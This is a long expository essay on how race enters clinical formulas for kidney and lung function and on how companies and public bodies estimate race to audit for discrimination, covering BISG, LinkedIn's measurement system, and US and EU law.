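Hospitals have used race more openly than the company behind COMPAS did, entering it into formulas for decades as a variable with its own weight. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, cite a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. Medical students led a campaign against the practice from 2019. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from their formulas for kidney function, lung function, heart disease risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions are also moving away from using race. Because doctors were already using these formulas, researchers could estimate who gained and who lost from the change.

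### A factor of 1.159

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the speed at which the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. For most people with raised creatinine, the standard American equation from 2009 was

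eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / κ)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

where κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. Take a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.44 milligrams per decilitre. Without the last factor his result is 52, and with it 60. A result that stays below 60 indicates chronic kidney disease, so the same blood test pointed to disease in a man whom the clinic had recorded as white and not in one whom it had recorded as Black.

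The developers included the factor because, in their data, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. Doctors often attributed this to muscle mass. But the equation applied the average difference to every patient recorded as Black. It had only two categories, so a patient with one Black and one white parent got one of two results, 16% apart, depending on how their race was recorded. In 2013 Martin Flamant and colleagues argued for a smaller factor for Europeans of African descent than for African Americans. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the factor measured something all Black people's bodies share.

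### The 2021 replacement

In July 2020 two American kidney organizations set up a task force on the question. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it recommended that every laboratory in the country switch at once to a new equation, which Lesley Inker and colleagues had fitted to the old data without race:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / κ)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

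The man in the example now gets 56, whatever his race. Some hospitals had already taken a simpler route and deleted the factor of 1.159, which would have given him 52. Inker's team compared the options in 4,050 people whose GFR researchers had measured directly. The table shows the median error in each group:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
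| 2009, factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Defenders of the race term are right that removing it had a drawback. The new creatinine equation's errors are almost equal in size for the two groups but run in opposite directions, and the difference between them more than doubled. In *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (2021), Hsu and colleagues studied 1,248 people with kidney disease and also found that leaving out race made creatinine-based estimates less accurate for Black participants. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, notes that this held even after Hsu's team adjusted for other influences on creatinine, so differences in muscle mass don't seem to fully explain it.

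These errors are small compared with the method's general imprecision, though. In both groups, about 13% of the new equation's estimates were off by more than 30%. With the old equation, the figure was 15% for Black participants and 10% or 11% for everyone else.

The last row of the table matters most for the argument about biology because equations that use only cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter, had never needed a race term. The race term therefore compensated for a weakness of the creatinine test rather than describing a difference in how Black people's kidneys work. Doctors who order both tests can largely do without it.

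Inker's team projected that the creatinine equation would raise the share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3%, or by about 620,000 people. Among other adults, the share would fall from 11.7% to 10.3%, or by about 3.1 million people. These projections are based on blood samples from a national survey conducted between 1999 and 2002. A new diagnosis can bring earlier treatment, but it can also be wrong, and people with a low GFR can't take some drugs. People who lose a diagnosis face the opposite risks. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the equation unevenly.

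### Lost years on the transplant list

The threshold with the most serious consequences was a GFR of 20. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls below 20. Waiting time largely determines who gets a kidney from a deceased donor. At a creatinine level of 3.5, the old equation gave the 60-year-old man a GFR of 17.8 if he was white and 20.6 if he was Black, so he could have started building up waiting time only if he was white. The new equation gives him 19.2 regardless of race.

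The 2009 equation was a racial project in Omi and Winant's sense because it treated race as a biological difference and helped determine who received donor kidneys.

In July 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, banned race-based estimates. The ban by itself changed little. OPTN counted 6,605 Black patients joining the kidney list in the six months before it and 6,629 in the six months after. It also did not help people already waiting. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* describes a further rule that, from January 2023, let transplant programmes backdate the waiting time of Black patients whom the old equation had delayed.

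The latest figures come from a March 2026 study of 181,314 transplant candidates by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). Lapid reports for Reuters that 21,119 Black patients had moved up the list by June 2025, and that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. BlackDoctor's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates* puts the total waiting time restored at 51,061 years, with a median of 1.7 years per patient.

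The study was not a randomized trial, but HCPLive (2026) reports a result that supports a causal reading. Transplants from living donors did not change significantly, and waiting time should not affect these because living donors usually give a kidney to someone they know. Transplants for other patients didn't fall significantly either. A specialist quoted in ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* takes this as evidence that the correction took nothing from anyone, which slightly overstates the finding. A patient who moves up a list passes someone else, and the loss would be hard to detect because it was spread over a much larger group while transplants in general were increasing slightly.

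The remedy also missed many of the people it was for. To get waiting time back, a patient needs an old blood test that would have qualified under the new equation. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 got time back (2.7 years on average, and in one case 21), while 104 had no suitable laboratory records. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) describes research by Jesse Schold, which found that 32% of Black candidates' listings nationwide received an adjustment in the first year. Schold suspects that patients with better access to care had more old test results to draw on, which would mean that patients with worse access were less able to get time back.

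Accuracy and equal access can conflict. In UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds*, the nephrologist Elaine Ku says that the equation that uses only creatinine may reduce racial differences in waiting time more than the one that adds cystatin C, although the second is more accurate. Black patients tend to reach transplant specialists later, and their disease may progress faster. If an equation underestimates their kidney function, their waiting time starts earlier, which offsets some of this delay but doesn't remove its causes.

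The correction also depended on race data, because programmes had to identify every Black candidate on their lists to undo the effect of the race term.

### A racial norm for lungs

Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out. The two main results are FEV₁, the volume in the first second, and FVC, the total. Taller people have bigger lungs, so doctors compare each result with the volume a reference equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. They report the result as a percentage of the predicted volume or as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below it. A result lower than that of 95% of healthy people counts as abnormal.

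*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* puts the lung function of Black people at 12% to 15% below that of white people of the same age, sex and height. Samuel Cartwright, a doctor on slave plantations, reported a "deficiency" of 20% in the nineteenth century and used it to defend slavery. In 1974 two researchers who had studied asbestos workers proposed a standard factor of 1.132 between the white and Black norms and attributed the difference to body build. If build is the cause, a lower norm for Black patients is correct. Critics think dirty air, dusty jobs and poor housing explain at least some of the gap. In that case, a Black patient whose lungs have been harmed by these conditions will look normal, because the norm comes from people harmed in the same way.

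The same adjustment has also protected Black workers. In 1978 the US government required it in the cotton industry so that employers could not use low readings to turn away Black applicants.

Separate racial equations became standard only later. In 2012 an international group published separate equations for white, African American, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. Ten years later it produced GLI-Global, a single equation that weights the four groups equally, and the American Thoracic Society endorsed it in 2023. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that GLI-Global is "race-neutral", as its supporters call it, only in the sense that doctors no longer choose an equation by race, since the equation is itself an average of racial ones. It also relies on the racial labels in the older data. Some participants had reported their own race, but at certain sites the investigators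 had assigned one race to everybody.

### Who gained and who lost

James Diao and colleagues (2024) estimated what would happen if the whole United States switched from the 2012 equations to GLI-Global. They used records of 369,077 people, and projected these changes:

| Outcome | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of non-obstructive lung impairment | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
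| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive disease | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Disqualified from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Veterans' disability payments per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

A lower score helps someone who is claiming a disability payment but harms someone who wants to be a firefighter, so whether the change favours a Black person depends on what the score is used for. The effect on surgery is even harder to judge. Bonner and colleagues found in 2023 that surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a Black patient's lung cancer. That could spare some patients a dangerous operation but deny others a cure.

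Some of the figures are upper limits. The firefighting row counts adults who work with dust or fumes, most of whom will never apply to a fire department. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs questioned the estimates. But even if the estimates are much too high, the effects are large given that Diao's team found the two sets of equations about equally good at predicting symptoms, hospital stays and deaths. Switching equations mostly moves people across fixed cut-offs, which produces more true and false positives among Black patients and fewer of both among white patients. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, sensibly conclude that doctors should re-examine the cut-offs as well as the equations.

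### How an average implies that 62% of the gap is social

The developers of GLI-Global said that it makes no assumption about how far social conditions cause the racial gap. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that any averaged equation has to imply one. For people of a given age, sex and height, let W and B be the volumes that the 2012 equations predict for a white and a Black person, and G the volume that GLI-Global predicts for both. The implied social share is

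φ = (G − B) / (W − B)

Let φ be the share of the gap between the white norm and the old Black norm that the new norm treats as damage rather than natural difference. If φ is 0, the old Black norm stands, and if φ is 1, Black patients have to meet the white norm. For example, if the white norm is 4.0 litres, the old Black norm is 3.5 and the new norm is 3.81, then φ is 0.31 / 0.5, or 62%. A Black man who exhales 3.0 litres goes from 86% of his predicted volume to 79%, just below the 80% that doctors usually regard as the lower limit of normal.

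To estimate φ for real people, Adibi and Sadatsafavi took 9,878 adults from a national health survey of 2007 to 2012. They calculated Z-scores for a whole range of norms between the Black and the white one, then chose the norm whose scores came closest to those from GLI-Global. The answer was 62% for Black adults, 39% for Asian adults and 13% for people of other races. Repeating the exercise with percentages of the predicted volume gave nearly the same results. (The four groups they list, which include Hispanic people, already add up to 9,878, so it is unclear whom the 13% describes.)

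These figures describe the equation and are not evidence about anyone's living conditions. Rearranging the formula shows why they differ between groups:

φ = 1 − (W − G) / (W − B)

The distance from the white norm to the common one, W − G, is the same for every group, so a group whose old norm was further below the white one gets a larger φ. In the example, a gap of 0.31 litres instead of 0.5 would give a φ of 39%. The percentages follow from giving four groups equal weight, not from a decision that pollution and poverty do more harm to Black lungs than to Asian ones.

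In an earlier study of the same survey, Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others estimated that social conditions explain 26.3% of the gap between Black and white adults and 6.6% of the gap between Asian and white adults. By that standard, GLI-Global overcorrects. But the true share could be well above 26%, because the estimate can only include conditions the survey recorded, and an adult's present income is a poor indicator of the air she breathed as a child.

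On the relational conception, institutions have placed groups in different neighbourhoods and jobs, which would produce a gap in lung function. "Black" in the old equations would then have stood partly for those placements. The lung data are compatible with this explanation but do not show how much of the gap it accounts for. Removing race from the equation does not show this either, because GLI-Global contains no more information about pollution or housing than the equations it replaced. To find out, researchers would have to measure those exposures directly, which fits the proposal to study racism rather than race.

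### Race-neutral equations and race-aware scores

Adibi and Sadatsafavi also apply two standard fairness criteria, independence and sufficiency, to the scores. Independence, the counterpart of demographic parity for scores, requires that a score carry no information about race. Sufficiency is another name for calibration.

Z-scores from the race-specific equations satisfy independence, because those equations compare each person with others of the same race, but they fail sufficiency. In 2012 Burney and Hooper found that Black and white people with the same FVC had the same risk of death. When a Black and a white patient have equal race-specific scores, the Black patient has a lower FVC and is therefore at greater risk. With GLI-Global, equal scores mean roughly equal risk, but average scores differ by race, so they fail independence.

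In the earlier example, suppose healthy volumes have a standard deviation of 0.5 litres in both groups. Under the race-specific equations, the average healthy man scores 0 whether he is Black or white, and 5% of each group fall below the lower limit of normal. GLI-Global does not adjust for race, so its scores are correlated with race. The average healthy Black man scores (3.5 − 3.81) / 0.5, or about −0.6, and the average healthy white man scores about +0.4. About 15% of healthy Black men and 2% of healthy white men fall below the limit.

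No equation can satisfy both criteria while average volumes differ between the groups and volume predicts death. Adibi and Sadatsafavi think sufficiency is right for treating patients, but warn that it may be unfair in hiring or insurance. If a firefighter with 3.0 litres performs worse than one with 3.8, a common standard is as defensible in a fire department as in a clinic. But if the cut-off is a rough screen that rejects many capable people, most of those it wrongly rejects could be Black.

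They also undermine a common argument for the new equations, that these predict illness as well as the old ones. They tested a deliberately silly equation that predicts the same FEV₁ for everyone, regardless of age, sex or height. Their measure was the chance that a person who died within ten years had a lower score than one who did not:

| Equation | Chance |
|---|---|
| Race-specific (2012) | 60% |
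| GLI-Global | 64% |
| Same prediction for everyone | 79% |

This equation probably predicts death better because lung volume shrinks with age and old people die sooner. It would be useless for telling a sick 80-year-old from a healthy one. Predicting death well is therefore weak evidence that an equation describes healthy lungs, and this applies equally to the race-specific equations and their replacement.

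Medical researchers might have seen some of these conflicts sooner if they had known the fairness literature. Adibi and Sadatsafavi checked seven reports in which medical societies reconsidered race in their formulas, and none cited a paper from the FAccT conference or a major machine learning conference. They also found that 519 of the 39,203 citations in FAccT papers from 2022 to 2024 (1.32%) were to leading medical journals. This second figure is weaker evidence that the two fields rarely cite each other's work, because most FAccT papers are not about medicine and the count leaves out general journals such as *Science*, which have published well-known work on bias in health care.

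### Doctors and patients disagree

Two medical societies have kept race in their calculators for the risks of chest surgery and of fractures from osteoporosis. They argued that removing it would reduce accuracy too much, and that this would mostly hurt underserved patients. Their position is reasonable for a formula that predicts an outcome people can check, such as death after surgery. It is harder to defend for a formula that estimates normal lung function, because nobody can observe how well a sick patient's lungs would have worked if she had been healthy.

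Patients seem more willing to accept race in formulas than many reformers are. Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries, with roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups. Three quarters were comfortable with race or ethnicity as a predictor, and 88% were comfortable if their doctor explained why it was used. Only 13% thought doctors should never use it in clinical decisions. For lung tests, 40% preferred the race-specific equations and 28% the race-averaged one. By contrast, in a separate survey of 66 American lung specialists, 64% recommended race-averaged equations and 9% race-specific ones.

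In another survey, 80% of 1,750 American adults wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race. That wording makes leaving race out sound careless, and probably few respondents in either survey knew how a race term could delay a transplant. Their answers are better evidence that patients want an explanation than that they have weighed the consequences.

Only 47% of respondents in the international survey were comfortable with a formula that used their postcode, which some designers prefer to race because it reflects social conditions more directly. Many who accepted the use of race in principle did not recognize themselves in the categories offered. Depending on the formula, between 22% and 43% said that none of its racial groups described them, so even a doctor who had explained the formula well would have had to guess which number to use.

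## How companies and public bodies obtain race data

Hospitals can ask patients for their race, but many other organizations that want to check their decisions for discrimination have little or no data on race. US law bars most lenders from asking applicants about race, though it requires mortgage lenders to ask. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, doesn't record taxpayers' race. LinkedIn, the professional networking site, asks its US members to report their race in a voluntary survey, but only about 6% have done so.

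For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), McKane Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or close to it. Some had no access to personal data, while others had a legal duty to collect demographic data and test for discrimination. Interviewees also raised problems that better software would not solve, such as how to define the categories, what counts as meaningful consent, and whether a private company should infer anyone's race. Andrus and colleagues therefore didn't conclude that companies should simply collect more data. Their 38 interviews can show what kinds of obstacles exist but can't establish how common each one is.

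### Estimating race from a surname and an address

An organization without race data can use imputation. The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers developed to study disparities in health care. It combines two sets of census figures. One gives the racial make-up of the people who have each common surname, and the other gives the share of each racial group that lives in each area. For someone with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is

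P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum runs over all the races, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 60% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. A man with this surname lives in an area that holds 0.1% of the country's Black population and 0.4% of its white population. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for Black and 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016 for white. The probability that he is Black is therefore 0.0006 / 0.0022, or 27%, compared with 60% based on his surname alone.

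The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and place of residence are unrelated, which is often false. For example, an Asian American called Nguyen is more likely than one called Patel to live in a Vietnamese neighbourhood.

The address is useful only because Americans live in segregated areas. If every area held the same share of the Black population as of the white population, P(g | r) would cancel out and the man's probability of being Black would be 60% wherever he lived. The dissimilarity index compares these same shares, so an address gives no information about whether someone is Black or white exactly when the index is zero. If the man moved to an area with 0.4% of the Black population and 0.1% of the white population, his probability would rise from 27% to 86%.

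BISG therefore relies on race as a relation, because it infers a person's race from where American society has placed each group. But it reports the result as a probability attached to one person, as if race were a fixed property the analyst couldn't quite see. It is more accurate to say that 27% of the people with this surname in this area are Black. Defenders can fairly reply that every statistical probability about an individual works this way, including a life insurer's. Reading the probability as a fact about one person does little harm when an auditor only adds up the probabilities of thousands of people, but it misleads when someone treats the 86% as a discovery about the man.

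### Which gaps the estimates can detect

An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. One is to assign each person the likeliest race. The other is to count each person fractionally, so that the man in the first example adds 0.27 of a person to the Black total and 0.73 to the white total. The rate for group j is then

μ(j) = Σ pᵢ(j) × fᵢ / Σ pᵢ(j)

where pᵢ(j) is the probability that person i belongs to group j, and fᵢ is the outcome, such as 1 for an approved loan and 0 for a refusal.

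Even if every probability is accurate, the measured gap can be wrong. Suppose 200 people apply for loans. Half have surnames and addresses that make them 80% likely to be Black, and the other half are 20% likely to be Black. Everyone else is white. Lender A approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants, whatever their surname or address. Lender B ignores the race of individuals but approves 50% of the first half and 70% of the second, because it dislikes the neighbourhoods where the first half live. The gaps between white and Black approval rates, in percentage points, are:

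| | True gap | Fractional counting | Likeliest race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 20 | 7 | 12 |
| Lender B | 12 | 12 | 20 |

Fractional counting measures lender B's gap exactly but misses nearly two thirds of lender A's, because it can't distinguish the Black applicants lender A rejects from the white applicants it approves when they share a surname and address. The method is good at detecting disparities that follow segregation but poor at detecting discrimination between neighbours. Assigning each applicant the likeliest race overstates one lender's gap and understates the other's.

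These errors have caused disputes. In 2013 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used imputed race to find racial disparities in car loans, and industry critics attacked its statistics. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues dealt with the problem more openly in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023) by reporting a range. They estimated that the IRS, which did not know anyone's race, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a large disparity even at the lower end.

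### LinkedIn's measurements without individual labels

LinkedIn now measures racial disparities in its own AI systems using probabilities of each member's race. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. They built it on the rule that LinkedIn should not assign any member a race. When a test begins, the system calculates six probabilities for each member from surnames, postcode areas and 2010 census tables, and it deletes the probabilities afterwards. It also uses survey answers from the 6% who responded. The company could not rely on the survey alone because members chose whether to respond. In an earlier analysis, about 35% of white respondents held senior roles, while the new system estimated 23% for white members in a broader sample.

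Two teams carry out each test. The responsible AI team has the probabilities, and the product team has the model's scores and the outcomes. Each team encrypts the members' identification numbers with its own key. The encryption gives the same result whichever key is applied first, so the teams can match their records without learning whose they are. The product team also encrypts the outcomes in a way that lets the other team add them up and multiply them by known numbers without reading them. The responsible AI team weights the encrypted outcomes by the probabilities and adds them up for each race. It then multiplies the top and bottom of each group's fraction by the same random number and sends both to the product team, which decrypts them and divides. The random number cancels out, leaving the product team with one rate per group.

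The survey answers get extra protection. Before a test, the system keeps each answer with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 5)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five categories at random. LinkedIn sets ε, which controls the strength of the protection, to 4.5, so about 5% of the answers are false and nobody can be certain that a given answer is real. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this is fairly weak protection by itself, and they rely on the encryption and deletion for most of the privacy. The system also lowers any probability above 0.825 by a random amount, since near-certain values would reveal who had answered the survey.

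They report two tests of working products. The first examined pairs of members whom a system had ranked in adjacent positions, and checked whether the lower-ranked one tended to turn out to be the better match, which would suggest that the system had ranked that person too low. The researchers combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one class and everyone else into another, and found no significant sign of unfair ranking in the top six positions. They merged the groups because six categories form 15 pairings, each of which needs plenty of data. But a system that ranked Black members too low and Hispanic members too high could pass this test.

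The second test measured whether a recommendation system served viewers of all six groups equally well, and again showed no significant difference. But every group's score was less than 80% of the score for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues think this is because they had to leave out people outside the United States and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws.

These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, which is a demanding standard. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, a difference of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the usual 5% level, but the 95% intervals overlap until the difference reaches 3.9. The intervals also do not account for errors in the probabilities. When many members have surnames and addresses that fit several races, fractional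 counting shrinks the measured gaps, as it did for lender A. Osoba and colleagues mention the last two problems.

Another LinkedIn metric, which the company calls a false positive rate, divides the number of wrongly flagged people by the total number of people in the group, not just the number for whom the outcome did not occur. Applied to COMPAS, LinkedIn's version would reduce the gap between Black and white defendants from 21.4 percentage points to 7.6.

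The researchers also compared the probabilities with the survey answers. Leaving out the address slightly improved the average fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups. One would expect this of a method that depends on segregation, because an address is most informative about groups that live in a few places.

### Does the objection to predicting gender apply to race?

Some critics think that no program should guess traits such as race or gender, however well it protects people's privacy. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, partly agree. They call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and they say every gender prediction does this to some degree. Legitimacy is separate from validity, which depends on whether a measurement supports the conclusions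 researchers draw from it. Even if an oppressive state's program classified people accurately, the state would have no right to use it.

Dong and Wang borrow a distinction from the writer Julia Serano between sexism that ranks men above women and sexism that punishes people for departing from gender norms. A man who harasses women in the street, for example, reacts to how a passer-by looks, whatever that person's gender identity. Estimates of perceived gender can therefore help to measure the first kind of sexism. They are unsuitable for measuring the second, and they contribute to it by misgendering transgender and non-binary people. Dong and Wang would allow researchers to impute gender only when it brings a benefit that nobody could reasonably achieve otherwise. They say researchers should also report results only for groups and estimate something narrow, such as the gender that a recruiter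 would perceive from a résumé.

They leave race to later work, though they expect many of their arguments to apply. Their argument about validity does apply to race, and they drew part of it from Hanna and colleagues' work on the subject. It also exposes a weakness in BISG, which estimates how people would report their race on a census form, not how a recruiter sees them. Airbnb's method suits its setting better. Hosts on the home-rental site see a guest's name and photograph, so the company had an outside partner record the race that these suggested.

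The part about legitimacy is harder to apply to race because it rests on each person's authority over their own gender. Few people think that individuals have the same authority over their race, which also depends on ancestry and on acceptance by others. American Indian tribes, for example, decide who their members are. A stronger objection to predicting race is that officials have repeatedly assigned races to people to deny them rights, as they did under Louisiana's laws, and could use a stored list of predictions in the same way. This objection mainly applies to labelling individuals and keeping the labels, so LinkedIn's design addresses much of it.

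Imputed race also has a limitation like the one Dong and Wang describe for gender. It can be used to compare established groups, but not to show how institutions treat people who don't fit the categories. LinkedIn's six categories count a Moroccan American as white, so the system could not detect a ranking that disadvantaged people with Arabic names.

### Race data that arrive late

Organizations that do ask people for their race may not have the answers in time. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, studied the records of 5.3 million adults at more than 1,000 American primary care practices. The national registry that collects these records received information on race late for 73% of patients, and at least 60 days late for more than half. The dates in the records show only when the registry received the information, so some of these patients may have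 told their clinic much earlier.

To measure the effect of late race data, the researchers reconstructed what an auditor would have seen just after the first quarter of 2018. Race was available for only 59% of the 1.8 million patients in that analysis. They calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group, then repeated the calculation with the race data that arrived later. The early figures were wrong by an average of 2.2 percentage points. Most were too low, because patients with late race data tended to be older and less healthy.

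Errors in the same direction partly cancel out when an auditor compares groups. For a common diabetes blood test, the early rates were off by 4.8 points on average, but the gaps between groups were off by only 1.3. Errors were larger in smaller areas. In Arkansas, early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but later data showed a gap of more than 5 points. At individual practices, 13% of the estimates were off by more than 10 points.

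Gosciak and colleagues imputed race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. This brought the rates for racial groups closer to the later figures for all six health measures, but it significantly improved the estimated gaps between groups for only three. The method distinguished Hispanic patients from others very well and Native American patients rather poorly.

Delays in reporting race data varied with the record system a practice used, so the software a practice buys can affect which patients an audit includes. A practice could benefit from sending its race data late if the missing patients would have made its disparities look worse. The study left out about 900,000 patients whose race the researchers could never establish, and nobody knows how including them would have changed the results.

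### The risks of collecting more

Faster and more complete collection would solve many of these problems, but Andrus and Sarah Villeneuve warned in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) that it creates others. Individuals may lose privacy, be put in the wrong category, or have their data used for something they did not expect. Groups face risks too, since a company might expand its surveillance of a minority in the name of fairness, or spread a false idea of what belonging to that minority means. The people affected may also lose their say over what counts as unfair treatment.

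LinkedIn's system deals well with the first of these risks because it creates no individual labels that could be leaked or misused. It does little about the last, since the company chose the categories, the metrics and the threshold for reporting a disparity, and members have no label to inspect or correct. A voluntary survey at least lets people choose their answer, but it probably can't replace estimates soon because the response has been low.

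People also may not find it less intrusive for a company to infer their race than to ask for it. In Adibi and Sadatsafavi's international survey, people were less comfortable with medical formulas that used their postcode than with ones that used race. The survey did not cover audits for discrimination, and people might feel differently if a company used their postcode only for that purpose.

### American lending law after the 2025 order

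The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race. Its rules restricted lenders' collection of race data, because a loan officer who doesn't know an applicant's race would find it harder to discriminate. Congress made an exception in 2010, when it required lenders to collect data on small-business loan applications, including whether women or minorities owned the business. The latest rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives lenders until January 1, 2028 to comply.

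On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate-impact liability to lending. It published a rule removing the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For decades, this test had made lenders liable for a disparate impact that they couldn't justify. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule also stops commercial lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which lenders had used to direct loans to groups that banks had underserved.

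The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits only intentional discrimination. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the statute lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims, and the Supreme Court may well agree with the agency. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* takes the opposing side. In May 2026, two housing and community groups sued to overturn the rule, together with BLDS and SolasAI, which test lending models for discrimination. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on July 21. The last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027.

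In housing, the plaintiffs note that the Supreme Court has read the Fair Housing Act as allowing disparate-impact claims, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). An auditor of mortgages therefore has a legal reason to compare outcomes between groups, as well as recorded race data, while an auditor of car loans has to impute race and can no longer use the effects test.

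The two legal standards fit different ideas of race. To prove intentional discrimination, an applicant usually has to show that the lender would have treated her better if she had been of another race. This standard suits the attribute view and its all-else-equal comparisons. In the prosecutor example, such a case would begin with the finding that Black and white arrestees with matching files faced the same charging rate. Under an effects test, the case would begin with the 18-point gap between the two groups, and the prosecutors would be asked to justify their harsher treatment of Brownsville. This test still sorts people into fixed racial categories, but it lets an auditor question an arrangement that disadvantages one group, without having to show that anyone intended it.

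The available data are also poorly suited to enforcing the new rule. Lender A still clearly breaks the law by rejecting Black applicants because they are Black, but imputed race misses most of this discrimination. Imputed race measures lender B's gap exactly, but under the rule lender B is liable only if someone can prove that it chose its neighbourhoods because of race. A better way to test lender A would be to send it matched applications, as researchers did with résumés.

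### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

European law treats racial or ethnic origin as sensitive data, which organizations may process only on specific grounds. The AI Act of 2024 added a ground that allowed companies developing high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, to process this data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to the developers and users of other AI. The regulation has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that, during the negotiations, lawmakers restored the condition that the processing must be strictly necessary.

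An organization that relies on Article 4a must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep other parties from getting them, and record why it needed them. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions address several of the dangers that Andrus and Villeneuve describe, but they make some audits harder. Gosciak and colleagues recommend repeating old assessments as more race data arrive, which is difficult if the earlier data have been deleted. The ban on access by other parties could also hinder an outside auditor checking a company's figures.

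Article 4a does not specify which racial or ethnic groups an auditor should compare. Osoba and colleagues think LinkedIn's method would be hard to apply in Europe for this reason. Americans disagree about the federal categories but widely use them, whereas the groups that matter in Europe vary between countries and can depend on migration, religion, or Roma or African descent. France does not collect racial statistics, and researchers there have used parents' country of origin as a substitute. An auditor can use this data to check how a hiring program treats the children of Senegalese immigrants, but cannot distinguish the immigrants' grandchildren from other people whose parents were born in France, even if employers still treat those grandchildren as Black.
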